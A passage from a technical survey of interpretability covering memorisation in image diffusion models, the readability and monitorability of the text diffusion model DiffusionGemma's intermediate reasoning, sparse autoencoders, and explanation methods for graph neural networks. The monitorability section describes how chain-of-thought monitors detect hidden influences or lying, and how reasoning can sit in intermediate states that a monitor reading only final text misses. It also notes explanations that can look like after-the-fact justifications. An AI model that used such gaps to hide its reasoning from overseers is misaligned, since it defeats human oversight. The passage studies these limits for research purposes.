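The units are also unlikely to contain the pictures. Two of them, one linked to images of people and the other to podcast covers, accounted for 17% of the verbatim prompts. A value unit produces only one number for each prompt token, so it can't by itself supply the details of many different photographs. Hintersdorf and colleagues describe single neurons as "responsible for memorizing" particular images, but they also say, more cautiously, that the units trigger the copying and other parts of the U-Net carry it out.

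### How local is memorisation?

*Finding DoRI* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) re-examined NeMo and Wanda, a method that removes individual weights from later sublayers. Several of NeMo's designers worked on the paper. Its test recovered memorised images after either method had apparently removed them, but did not reproduce images the model had never memorised. Both methods had therefore broken the link between the original prompt and the image without deleting the image.

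Kowalczuk and colleagues also give three kinds of evidence that memorisation is less local than the earlier results suggested.

- Many different text representations lead to the same memorised image. For one image, 100 of them were at least as spread out as random ones.
- These representations produce very different activations inside the U-Net. The differences were about as large as those between prompts for different memorised images.
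- The weights selected for removal depend on which representation the researchers use. NeMo and Wanda also disagree about location. NeMo selected units in only four of the seven layers it searched, while Wanda selected weights in all the layers examined.

This is strong evidence that neither method had found where an image is stored. It doesn't rule out a compact store somewhere else, because different activations could still depend on some of the same weights. The researchers also compared activations only at the first denoising step, so the activations might converge at later steps. Using Wanda to remove 10% of the weights instead of 1% did eliminate the memorised images, but it badly damaged the model's ability to generate other images.

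*Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses "local" in a different sense, for cases where the model copies only part of a training image. At the last denoising step, the copied patches attend unusually strongly to the final text token. This pattern shows where in the image the copying occurs, but not where in the network's weights the memory is stored.

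Since removing selected weights had failed, Kowalczuk and colleagues retrained the whole denoiser to produce pictures that were similar to the memorised ones but not copies. They mixed in ordinary training images to preserve its general abilities. After five passes through the data, their test could recover only 2% of the memorised images. This is better evidence of deletion than a blocked prompt, although a stronger test might recover more. The FID also improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Training only small LoRA matrices did not remove the images.

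## Can the reasoning of a text diffusion model be followed?

People care more about how a language model reached its answer than about how an image model produced its picture. Most chatbots write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and many write out their intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers read this text, or use another model to check it, for signs of cheating or dangerous plans. Text diffusion models revise many tokens at once, so the finished text may not show the order in which they worked something out.

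### How DiffusionGemma writes

DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model from Google DeepMind with open weights. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), its developers made it by retraining Gemma 4 26B A4B, a language model that writes from left to right. DiffusionGemma instead works on a canvas of 256 tokens.

During training, the developers add noise to a text by replacing some of its tokens with random ones from a vocabulary of about 262,000, and the model learns to predict the originals. To generate text, it starts with 256 random tokens and repeats three operations up to 48 times.

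1. The denoiser reads the prompt and the whole canvas, and gives every token in the vocabulary a probability at each position.
2. A sampler draws a token for each position. It keeps the tokens at the positions where the probabilities are most certain and puts new random tokens everywhere else.
3. The next step receives this new canvas and also a continuous vector for each position.

The vector for position $i$ is an average of token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities:

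$$s_i = \sum_v p_i(v)\,e_v$$

Here $e_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, the vector that represents it inside the model. A small network transforms $s_i$, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas. *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) justifies passing such vectors on the grounds that drawing a single token throws away the model's uncertainty. If "cat" has a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, the canvas can hold only one, but the vector contains both.

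The process stops early once the predictions are confident and no longer changing, after about 12 steps on average. The model then fixes the canvas and starts the next one. This makes it about five times as fast as Gemma 4, but less accurate. It scored 69.1% on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, compared with 88.3% for Gemma 4.

### Opaque serial depth

An ordinary language model can carry out only a limited number of operations in sequence before it has to write a token, which is one reason to expect it to leave readable traces when it solves a hard problem. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) introduces a measure based on this idea. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation with no readable state along it.

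To calculate it, they break a network into simple operations on at most two numbers. Operations that can run at the same time count as one step. Adding four numbers has a depth of 2, because a circuit can add two pairs at once and then add the results. Adding $n$ numbers has a depth of $\log_2 n$, rounded up. Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output.

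| Layer | Multiply | Add | Set negatives to zero | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

In an ordinary language model, the count starts again at every token, so the depth of a long answer is only that of one pass through the network. For DiffusionGemma, the result depends on whether the vectors passed between steps count as readable. Google DeepMind researchers calculated both cases in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*

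| Model | Opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, vectors unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |

These figures are upper bounds. The largest figure assumes that the model runs all 48 steps. The researchers estimate that the usual depth is about a third of that, because the model normally stops early. Their automatic tool also counts a sorting operation that only makes the computation more efficient, so the ratios are approximate. Depth measures how much hidden sequential computation a design allows, not how much the trained model does.

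### Are the vectors readable?

To find out, the researchers limited what the vectors could contain. In one version, they kept the probability of every token above 3% and spread the rest evenly over the remaining vocabulary. In the example above, "cat" and "dog" would keep their 0.6 and 0.3, and about 262,000 other tokens would share the remaining 0.1. In another, they kept the eight most likely tokens. They applied each limit at every step and position and tested the model on coding, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. With either limit, the model did as well as the unmodified version.

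So the model doesn't seem to need anything in the vectors beyond a few likely tokens, at least on average over these benchmarks. But the limited vectors still contain the exact probabilities of those tokens, which could carry information that a list of the tokens wouldn't show. The researchers also leave open whether the limit causes failures on particular problems.

A short list of tokens is useful to a reader only if the tokens make sense. The researchers therefore generated answers to 800 user prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and compared the likely tokens at each step with the finished text. They sorted each token into one of five categories:

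- the final token at the same position;
- a final token up to ten positions away;
- a token similar in meaning to the final one at that position;
- a token similar in meaning to a final one nearby;
- anything else, which they counted as uninterpretable.

With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of tokens fell into the first four categories even at the earliest steps. The vectors therefore seem to contain mostly guesses about the text being written. Keeping the top eight tokens instead produced many more uninterpretable ones, especially at late steps. By then the model often gives one token nearly all the probability, and the other seven are close to noise, although the researchers can't rule out that they carry information.

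The categories are fairly broad. "Similar" means among the 50 nearest tokens in the embedding space of another Gemma model, so about 1,000 different tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary, could match a given position. A comma or a common word would match almost any passage. Comparing the likely tokens with an unrelated answer would show how many of the matches come from such tokens.

### Readable states and an understood algorithm

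Someone may be able to read each state, which the researchers call "variable transparency", without understanding how one state leads to the next, which they call "algorithmic transparency". In the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, the model's developers cite the study as evidence that the design preserves algorithmic transparency. This overstates the study, which describes algorithmic transparency as harder to achieve for diffusion models and offers only case studies of it.

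In one case, the researchers asked the model how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to give its answer before its reasoning. The correct answer is 8, from 21² = 441 to 28² = 784. At step 3, the model gave about equal probability to a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and the most likely two-digit answer was 12. At step 4, the leading answer was 9, which would be correct if 400 counted. Over the next three steps, the model filled in the square roots of the two endpoints, and the answer changed to 8.

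An ordinary model would have had to commit to its answer before writing any of the explanation. DiffusionGemma's intermediate states show that it wrote the explanation before correcting the answer, although the answer comes first in the finished text, which makes the explanation look like a justification added afterwards. This order doesn't prove that the explanation caused the correction, but a researcher could test that by changing the square roots partway through and checking whether the answer still becomes 8. Sometimes the model never corrects an early wrong answer.

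In another case, part of the reasoning appeared in the intermediate text but not in the final output. The researchers asked for a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous two, with the word "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In the Fibonacci sequence, for example, 5, 8, 13, 21 would become 5, 8, 1Gold, 21. The model needs the value 13 to calculate 21, but it must not leave the 3 in the text. In successful runs, it often wrote the 3 first, filled in the later numbers, and only then replaced the digit with "Gold".

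Other behaviour was easier to interpret. When the researchers asked for two sentences about photosynthesis, the model's first step gave nearly 100% probability to padding at every position after 55, before it had settled on the words. The final answer was 50 tokens long. In code, the model often wrote the main logic before the variable definitions and comments that come earlier in the program.

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, independently measured the order of writing. They calculated the rank correlation between each token's position and the step at which the sampler first accepted it, where 1 means strict left-to-right order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual answers and open-ended prose, and −0.04 for JSON, a structured data format. The sampler often accepts a dozen or more tokens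 together, so the order within each step is unknown. In 380 of 600 runs, the sampler later withdrew at least one token it had accepted.

### What a monitor can detect

Monitorability is how well a reader of a model's output can detect particular facts about how the model produced it. The DeepMind researchers compared the monitorability of DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 using tests by Guan and others. Some tests add a hint to a multiple-choice question. If the hint changes the answer, a second model, the monitor, reads the response and tries to detect the hint's influence. Other tests check whether the monitor can find a theorem or physical law that any correct solution needs.

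The two models were about equally monitorable on the six datasets that allowed a comparison. Six other datasets didn't allow one. On five of them, at least one model reacted too little to the change in its input. On the sixth, which tests for lying about an impossible task, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved.

Two other differences between the models make the result hard to interpret. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning on every test, and Guan and others had found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. Its shorter reasoning would tend to lower DiffusionGemma's score, so this difference by itself makes the result more encouraging.

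DiffusionGemma can revise tokens freely within a canvas, but it finishes each canvas before starting the next, so a long chain of reasoning still runs from left to right across canvases. On seven capability benchmarks, its responses averaged 4,001 tokens, or about 16 canvases. The monitorability tests also involved many canvases, and the researchers acknowledge that reasoning within a single canvas could be harder to monitor. Testing this would require problems that the model can solve in fewer than 256 tokens.

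The monitor also read only the finished text, so it could not have seen a digit like the 3 that became "Gold". Giving it the intermediate states would help, but with 12 steps per canvas it would have to read at least 12 times as much text.

### Sparse autoencoders for text diffusion

Researchers can study the computation within a denoising step using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which have also been applied to image models. *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on two text diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B. These models start with mask symbols instead of random tokens and fill them in over many steps. Masked positions may need different features from positions with visible words, so the researchers trained separate SAEs for each kind of position, with about 16,000 features per SAE.

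Wang and colleagues first replaced a layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how well the model still predicted the hidden words. This replacement makes an ordinary language model's predictions worse, but in Dream's early layers it sometimes improved them when few features were active. Wang and colleagues count this in the SAEs' favour, but a reconstruction that improves the predictions has also changed the computation it is supposed to reproduce.

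They then steered the text by adding a feature's direction to the activations at each of 30 denoising steps, and compared Dream with Qwen-2.5-7B, an ordinary language model of similar size. They scored the steering as $C + 0.3P$, where $C$ measures how much more the text expresses the feature's concept and $P$ is the relative fall in perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is. $P$ is negative when steering makes the text less fluent.

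| Layer | Qwen | Dream, SAE for masked positions | Dream, SAE for visible positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream had the best score at every layer except 14. In the first three rows, though, steering expressed the concept about as strongly in Qwen as in Dream, and Dream scored higher mainly because its text lost less fluency. The clearest difference is at layer 27, where $C$ was 0.03 for Qwen but 0.29 and 0.33 for Dream. The comparison also gives the diffusion model an advantage, because the researchers can push the same passage in the same direction 30 times, while an ordinary model writes each token only once.

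SAEs trained on the base version of Dream worked almost as well on the version trained to follow instructions, except at layer 27, which gave the most control. Researchers would need to train a new SAE for that layer.

Wang and colleagues also used the features to compare different orders of filling in the words. On school mathematics problems, Dream got 8% right when it filled positions in random order, and 56% and 59% with two orders that filled the most certain positions first. In the more accurate runs, the active features at masked positions changed more in the early steps and then settled. Features in the deep layers kept changing even after the model had fixed a word, probably because the words around it were still changing. With only three orders compared, this is a correlation that may help explain the difference in accuracy. It doesn't identify the algorithm that solves the problems.

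### Would other text diffusion models be as readable?

Researchers disagree about whether DiffusionGemma's vectors should count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested judging a state either by testing whether people can use it to answer questions about the model's reasoning or by asking what training optimised it for. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) develops the second approach into a strict rule, under which a state is readable only if pretraining taught the model to produce human-understandable output there and nobody has since added other kinds of output or changed what the output means.

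By this rule, Dream and LLaDA have low opaque serial depth because they pass only tokens between steps. DiffusionGemma has high depth because it also passes vectors, regardless of the results of the experiment with likely tokens. A company can apply the rule before training a model, whereas the DeepMind test needs a finished one. Sheffield and colleagues doubt that reading a model's internals can fully replace a chain of thought, and predict that this will work less well in larger models. They don't think low depth guarantees legible reasoning, because they suspect that even diffusion models that pass only tokens will reason less legibly than ordinary language models.

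The DeepMind researchers warn against extending their results to other models. DiffusionGemma's vectors are mixtures of token embeddings, which pushes them towards being readable. Other designs lack this constraint. *Simplex Diffusion Models* describes one that passes on the network's last hidden activations directly. In *Loopholing All the Way* (2026), the denoiser receives tokens only at the start and a continuous state at every later step. The DeepMind researchers add that heavy training on final results alone could make the vectors harder to read, and that larger canvases might have less readable intermediate states. No independent group appears to have repeated either the experiment with likely tokens or the monitorability comparison.

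## Which part of a graph led to a graph neural network's prediction?

When a GNN labels a molecule as likely to cause mutations, a chemist will want to know which atoms and bonds led to the label. Explanation methods usually return an explanatory subgraph, a part of the input graph offered as the reason for the prediction.

Gradient heat maps are poorly suited to graphs. A gradient measures the effect of slightly weakening an edge, but an edge is either present or absent. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) point out in *GNNExplainer* that the gradient can be very large over a tiny interval and uninformative elsewhere. The problem with attention weights is that a GNN gives each edge the same weights whichever node's label it is predicting, even though an edge may matter for one node and not for another.

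### GNNExplainer

Ying and colleagues instead looked for a small part of the graph that is enough to preserve the prediction. They state the goal in terms of mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI\big(Y,(G_S,X_S)\big) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S,\ X=X_S)$$

Here $Y$ is the predicted label, $G_S$ is the subgraph and $X_S$ holds the attributes of its nodes. The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty and is zero when one label has all the probability. Since $H(Y)$ is the same for every subgraph, the task is to find the subgraph that leaves the least uncertainty about the label.

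Entropy is the same whether a subgraph makes the network 90% sure of "harmless" or 90% sure of "mutagenic". To explain a particular label $y$, Ying and colleagues therefore minimise the negative log-probability of $y$ instead.

Trying every subgraph is impossible for all but the smallest graphs, because 20 edges already allow more than a million combinations. GNNExplainer avoids the search by letting each edge be partly present. It gives every edge a trainable number $M_{ij}$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns this into a weight between 0 and 1 that scales the messages along the edge. The main part of the loss is then

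$$-\log P\big(y \mid A\odot\sigma(M),\ X\big) + \lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\sigma(M_{ij})$$

where $A$ is the table of which nodes share an edge, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on the size of the explanation. A further term pushes the weights towards 0 or 1.

A second mask, $F$, selects node attributes. An entry of 1 in $F$ keeps the real attribute, and an entry of 0 replaces it with a random value $Z$ drawn from the data: $X = Z + (X_S - Z)\odot F$. Setting masked attributes to zero instead would be misleading if zero is itself a meaningful value.

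The whole procedure is a short training run in which the GNN's own weights never change.

1. Take the part of the graph that can affect the prediction. For a node's label in a three-layer GNN, this is everything within three edges.
2. Run the GNN on the masked graph and compute the loss.
3. Adjust both masks by gradient descent, and repeat for 100 to 300 rounds.
4. Discard the edges with low weights and keep the connected piece that contains the node. For a whole-graph label, keep the largest connected piece.

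For example, suppose a GNN gives nitromethane a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Without its hydrogens, nitromethane is a carbon atom joined to a nitro group, which is one nitrogen with two oxygens. The weights and probabilities in this example are invented.

| Stage or alternative | C–N | N–O | N–O | Probability | $-\log P$ | Size penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
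| Whole molecule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.30 | 0.405 |
| Start of training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.511 | 0.15 | 0.661 |
| End of training | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.128 | 0.19 | 0.318 |
| Only one N–O bond kept | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.11 | 1.314 |

Training converges on the two N–O bonds, so the explanation is the nitro group. Dropping one of them would reduce the size penalty by 0.08 but lower the log-probability by more than 1. However, the result depends heavily on the penalty's weight, $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 2$, an empty graph with a probability of 0.05 would have a loss of 3.00, lower than any row in the table.

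The last step of the procedure can also change the result. The trained mask still lets through a tenth of the message between carbon and nitrogen, but the final subgraph lets through none. The GNN might give the nitro group alone a probability of only 0.70, so it is worth running the network again on the subgraph shown to the user.

Ying and colleagues tested GNNExplainer on artificial graphs with planted motifs. For one test, they attached 80 five-node "houses" to a random graph of 300 nodes and trained a GNN to label each node by its place in a house. They treated the house as the correct explanation. GNNExplainer picked out the right edges 17.1% more accurately than gradients or attention on average, and 43.0% more accurately on the hardest set. However, they set the number of edges it returned to match the true motif. For real graphs they set it to 10, so the size of an explanation was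 largely their choice rather than a finding about the network.

### One explainer for many graphs

GNNExplainer starts from scratch for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trained a single explainer, PGExplainer, on many predictions at once. It is a small network that reads the GNN's final vectors $z_i$ and $z_j$ for the two ends of an edge and puts out a score:

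$$\omega_{ij} = \text{MLP}\big([z_i; z_j]\big)$$

An edge with a higher score is more likely to be in the explanation. During training, PGExplainer uses these scores to sample a graph whose edges can be partly present, runs the GNN on it, and adjusts the small network so that the GNN's predictions stay the same. When PGExplainer explains a node's label, the small network also takes that node's vector as input.

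Once trained, PGExplainer explains a new graph by scoring each edge, without further optimisation. In Luo and colleagues' tests, it produced explanations up to 108 times faster than GNNExplainer. It also found the planted motifs more accurately, which they attribute to training the shared network on many examples. PGExplainer scores only edges, not node attributes. The shared network can also give a poor explanation for an unusual graph that the GNN handles differently from the rest, and people often want explanations for such graphs.

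### Searching for connected subgraphs

Scoring edges separately can produce scattered pieces that are hard to interpret. SubgraphX, which Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations*, searches only connected subgraphs. It starts with the whole graph and deletes one node at a time, keeping the largest piece if the graph splits, until the subgraph is small enough. It chooses deletions using Monte Carlo tree search, which at first favours deletions it has rarely tried and later favours those that led to high scores.

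The score is a Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. One player is the candidate subgraph, and each nearby node outside it is another. The subgraph's value is the average rise in the predicted probability when it joins a group of the others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the GNN gives nitromethane a probability of 0.05 with every atom blanked out, 0.10 with only the carbon, 0.70 with only the nitro group, and 0.90 with both. The value of the nitro group is then

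$$\tfrac12\big[(0.70-0.05)+(0.90-0.10)\big] = 0.725$$

and the carbon's is 0.125. Together they account for the full rise of 0.85.

With more players there are too many groups to try, so SubgraphX samples 100 of them and leaves out nodes too far away to exchange messages with the subgraph. It blanks a node by setting its attributes to zero but keeps its edges, because GNNs are very sensitive to structural changes. The network can therefore still respond to the shape of the part that is supposed to be missing.

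The three papers disagree about what a good explanation of mutagenicity looks like. Ying and colleagues counted GNNExplainer as successful because it highlighted a carbon ring along with nitro and amino groups. Luo and colleagues counted the ring as a mistake, since rings are also common in harmless molecules. Yuan and colleagues, using a smaller set of 188 molecules, counted carbon rings as a success for SubgraphX. All three groups judged the explanations by chemistry, but a network could rely on rings even if a chemist wouldn't. Finding out whether it does requires a test of faithfulness.

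### Following walks through the layers

GNNExplainer gives each edge one weight for all layers, so the weight can't show in which layer a message mattered. Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks*, assign credit to walks instead. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing* (2026) defines a walk as a sequence of nodes, one for each layer, starting at the input. A walk may stay at the same node from one layer to the next.

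The four-node graph A–B–C–D from the introduction shows the idea exactly, because its message passing only adds numbers. The nodes started at 1, 2, 0 and 5, and B reached 13 after two rounds. Eight walks end at B:

| Middle node | Walks and contributions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A | A→A→B: 1; B→A→B: 2 | 3 |
| B | A→B→B: 1; B→B→B: 2; C→B→B: 0 | 3 |
| C | B→C→B: 2; C→C→B: 0; D→C→B: 5 | 7 |

A method that scores nodes would attribute 6 to B's starting value, but it wouldn't show that 4 of this came from walks that left B and returned through a neighbour.

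Real GNNs have non-linear layers, where contributions don't simply add up. GNN-LRP, Schnake and colleagues' method, handles these with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts with the output and passes credit backwards one layer at a time. For a common type of GNN, the rule is

$$R_{jKL\dots} = \sum_{k\in K}\frac{a_{JK}\,h_j\,\hat w_{jk}}{\sum_{J'}\sum_{j'\in J'}a_{J'K}\,h_{j'}\,\hat w_{j'k}}\;R_{kL\dots}$$

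Capital letters denote nodes, and small letters denote units within them. The method passes the credit of each unit $k$ in node $K$ back to the units $j$ in the previous layer in proportion to how much they contributed to it, which depends on the edge $a_{JK}$, the activation $h_j$ and the weight $\hat w_{jk}$. The hat means that the method enlarges positive weights, which makes the scores less noisy.

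Schnake and colleagues checked the scores by adding nodes to an empty graph in the order given by each method and averaging the GNN's output over the additions. On one set of artificial graphs, the average was 3.92 for GNN-LRP, 3.81 for GNNExplainer and 1.39 for a random order. On a network that classified the sentiment of sentences, GNNExplainer did slightly better, with 20.23 compared with 20.05 for GNN-LRP. GNN-LRP therefore finds important nodes about as well as GNNExplainer, and the main benefit of its walks is the extra detail.

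Scoring every walk takes a lot of computation, because the basic method needs a separate pass through the network for each one. If every node has two neighbours and a walk can also stay at the same node, a graph of 25 nodes has 675 walks in a three-layer GNN and about 1.5 million in a ten-layer one. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to find the most relevant walks without listing them all. The computation no longer grows exponentially with depth, but the search is exact only for walks between individual units and approximate for walks between nodes.

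### The smallest change that alters the prediction

A subgraph that is enough for a prediction may not be necessary for it. If a molecule has two nitro groups and either is enough for the prediction, GNNExplainer can return just one, and removing that one won't change the prediction. A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the graph that would change the prediction.

CF-GNNExplainer, by Lucic, ter Hoeve and colleagues (2021), looks for the smallest set of edges whose deletion changes the label. Like GNNExplainer, it learns a mask over the edges by gradient descent, but it rewards a changed prediction and penalises the number of deletions. Suppose that cutting one N–O bond in nitromethane lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.35. That bond alone is then a complete counterfactual explanation, whereas GNNExplainer needed both bonds to keep the prediction.

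On three standard datasets, CF-GNNExplainer found counterfactuals for most predictions by removing fewer than three edges on average, with at least 94% accuracy. *Explaining Predictions from Machine Learning Models* (2022) defines accuracy here as removing edges already known to be crucial to the original prediction.

Deleting parts of a graph is not enough to explain a prediction that depends on something missing. If a GNN classifies a molecule as harmless because it has no nitro group, the informative change is to add one. *A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes several newer methods that can add edges as well as delete them. One is *ATEX-CF* (2026), which borrows techniques for attacking GNNs, since an attacker also looks for a small change that alters the prediction. Adding or deleting edges may produce a molecule that could not exist,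 and the GNN's response to it may reveal little about real chemistry.

### Costs and trade-offs

The times in this table are averages that Yuan and colleagues measured on 50 molecules with about 25 atoms each.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs from the GNN | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | Which edges and attributes are enough to keep this prediction? | Gradients | 16.2 seconds per graph |
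| PGExplainer | Which edges does a rule learned from many predictions select? | Node vectors and gradients | 362 seconds of training, then 0.02 seconds per graph |
| SubgraphX | Which connected subgraph adds most to the prediction? | Outputs and the number of layers | 77.8 seconds per graph |
| GNN-LRP | By which routes did information reach the output? | Weights and activations | One pass per walk |
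| CF-GNNExplainer | Which smallest deletion changes the prediction? | Gradients | A new optimisation per prediction |

At these speeds, PGExplainer's faster explanations make up for its training time after 23 graphs compared with GNNExplainer, and after five compared with SubgraphX. Of the five methods, only SubgraphX works with black-box access, though it also requires the number of layers in the GNN.

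SubgraphX took longer but also scored higher in Yuan and colleagues' test. Removing the subgraph it chose lowered the predicted probability by 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. The test favours SubgraphX, which chooses subgraphs partly by how far the prediction falls without them, while GNNExplainer looks for a part of the graph that is enough on its own to produce the prediction.

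Researchers still disagree about how to handle edges that matter only together. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, argue that earlier methods test edges one at a time and so miss the joint effect of the bonds in a nitro group. The objection holds for methods that delete single edges, but GNNExplainer trains all its edge weights together and can keep both bonds, as in the nitromethane example. The paper's method, SeeExplainer, divides the graph into groups of nodes and measures the effect of removing each group. It beat six other methods on all ten datasets, but was not compared with SubgraphX. The other methods also had to return explanations of several fixed sizes, while SeeExplainer chose its own size, so part of its lead may come from returning larger subgraphs.

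### Explaining a whole class

Explaining predictions one by one is a slow way to find out what a GNN has learned about a class. Ying and colleagues tried to combine GNNExplainer's results by lining up the subgraphs for many members of a class and taking the median, but matching graphs to one another is difficult. Wang and Shen (2022), in *GNNInterpreter*, needed no particular input. Their method generates a new graph that the GNN considers typical of a class $c$, by maximising

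$$\phi_c(G) + \mu\,\cos\big(\psi(G),\bar\psi_c\big)$$

The first term is the GNN's score for the class before it becomes a probability. The second term, weighted by $\mu$, measures how closely the GNN's vector for the generated graph, $\psi(G)$, matches the average vector for real training graphs of that class. GNNInterpreter uses gradient ascent to learn a probability for every possible edge and for every type of node, then samples a graph from these probabilities.

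The second term keeps the graph realistic. When Wang and Shen left it out for mutagenic molecules, the generated graph had a higher score but no nitro groups, compared with five when they included it. The method took 12 seconds per class on this network, compared with 128 for XGNN, an earlier method that trains a second network to build the graphs.

One GNN classified coloured graphs by their planted motifs with 99.64% accuracy. Graphs in one class, House-X, contained a five-node house with an X across its square wall. GNNInterpreter produced a graph that the GNN assigned to this class with a probability of 1, even though it did not contain the motif. Wang and Shen guessed that the GNN relied on how many neighbours of different colours each node had, instead of the whole shape.

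They tested this with eight decoys that fit the suspected rule but were not the House-X motif, attaching each one to the same 5,000 graphs. The GNN labelled between 2,749 and 4,403 of the graphs as House-X, depending on the decoy, an error rate of 55% to 88%. Ordinary test accuracy had not exposed the shortcut, presumably because the test graphs rarely contained anything like the decoys. But the GNN recognised the true motif in 4,990 graphs, far more often than it mistook any decoy for the motif, so it must also use something that the rule leaves out.

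GNNInterpreter also generated a graph for the "harmless" class of molecules. The graph had no distinctive pattern, but the GNN classified it as harmless with probability 1. Wang and Shen suspect that the network predicts "harmless" by default. If so, no subgraph is responsible for that label, and a method that always returns a subgraph will mislead its users.

### A new class of antibiotics

Explanations have also helped researchers choose which compounds to test in a laboratory. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, lists predicting whether a molecule inhibits bacterial growth among the problems that GNNs can handle. Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Discovery of a Structural Class of Antibiotics with Explainable Deep Learning*, used explanations of such predictions to look for groups of related drugs.

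They first tested in the laboratory whether each of 39,312 compounds stopped the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* from growing and whether it harmed human cells. They trained groups of GNNs on the results and used them to score 12,076,365 other compounds. For compounds with high predicted activity and low predicted toxicity, they looked for a rationale, meaning a small part of the molecule that the GNNs would still score as active by itself. They found these parts with Monte Carlo tree search, as SubgraphX does. Compounds that shared a rationale formed a possible structural class.

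Wong and colleagues then tested 283 compounds. Active compounds were more common among those in a class derived from a rationale. One class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA) and vancomycin-resistant enterococci, and bacteria did not readily develop resistance to it. In mice, it reduced the number of bacteria in skin and thigh infections caused by MRSA.

The GNNs' predictions, not the explanations, narrowed 12 million compounds to a manageable number. The explanations grouped the separate hits into families that chemists could investigate, which helped the chemists decide what to test. The higher rate of active compounds in those families is evidence that the grouping was useful.

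The laboratory results don't show that the rationales were faithful. A compound that kills bacteria confirms the prediction, whatever part of the molecule the GNNs relied on. To check a rationale, a researcher would have to alter the part of the molecule it identifies and see whether the GNNs' score falls. Making the altered compound and testing it on bacteria would instead show whether that part is responsible for the drug's effect.

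## Do explanations of graph neural networks match what the network computed?

Two tests of whether an explanatory subgraph is faithful are common. One keeps only the subgraph $S$ and checks whether the prediction survives, which would make $S$ sufficient. The other removes $S$ from the graph $G$ and checks whether the prediction fails, which would make $S$ necessary. If $f$ is the probability that the network gives to its original label, both tests can use the same sign convention:

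$$\text{keep-only drop} = f(G)-f(S), \qquad \text{removal drop} = f(G)-f(G\setminus S)$$

Suppose a network gives a molecule a 0.90 probability of being mutagenic. With the subgraph alone, the probability is 0.85, so the keep-only drop is 0.05. Without the subgraph, it is 0.30, so the removal drop is 0.60. A good explanation has a small keep-only drop and a large removal drop. The subgraph is therefore nearly sufficient, and the network also depends on it. The other rows of this table use invented numbers to show how the two tests can disagree.

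| Explanation | Keep-only drop | Removal drop |
|---|---|---|
| The subgraph above | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| One of two nitro groups, either of which is enough | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One of two bonds that matter only together | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| The whole molecule | 0.00 | 0.85 |

The explanation in the last row has the best scores but is useless, so the scores mean little without the size of the subgraph.

Papers name and combine these quantities differently. *Fidelity−* usually means the keep-only drop and *Fidelity+* the removal drop. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) subtracts the first from the second, which would give 0.55 here. *BAGEL* (2022) calls the keep-only drop "sufficiency", so a lower score means a more sufficient subgraph. *GInX-Eval* (2023) averages the absolute value of the keep-only drop and subtracts the result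 from 1, so the example would score 0.95. The absolute value matters when the network is more confident on the subgraph alone than on the full graph. If its confidence on the subgraph were 0.97, the signed drop would be −0.07, which is lower than the 0 of a perfect match and so looks better, while the absolute version would count it as an error of 0.07.

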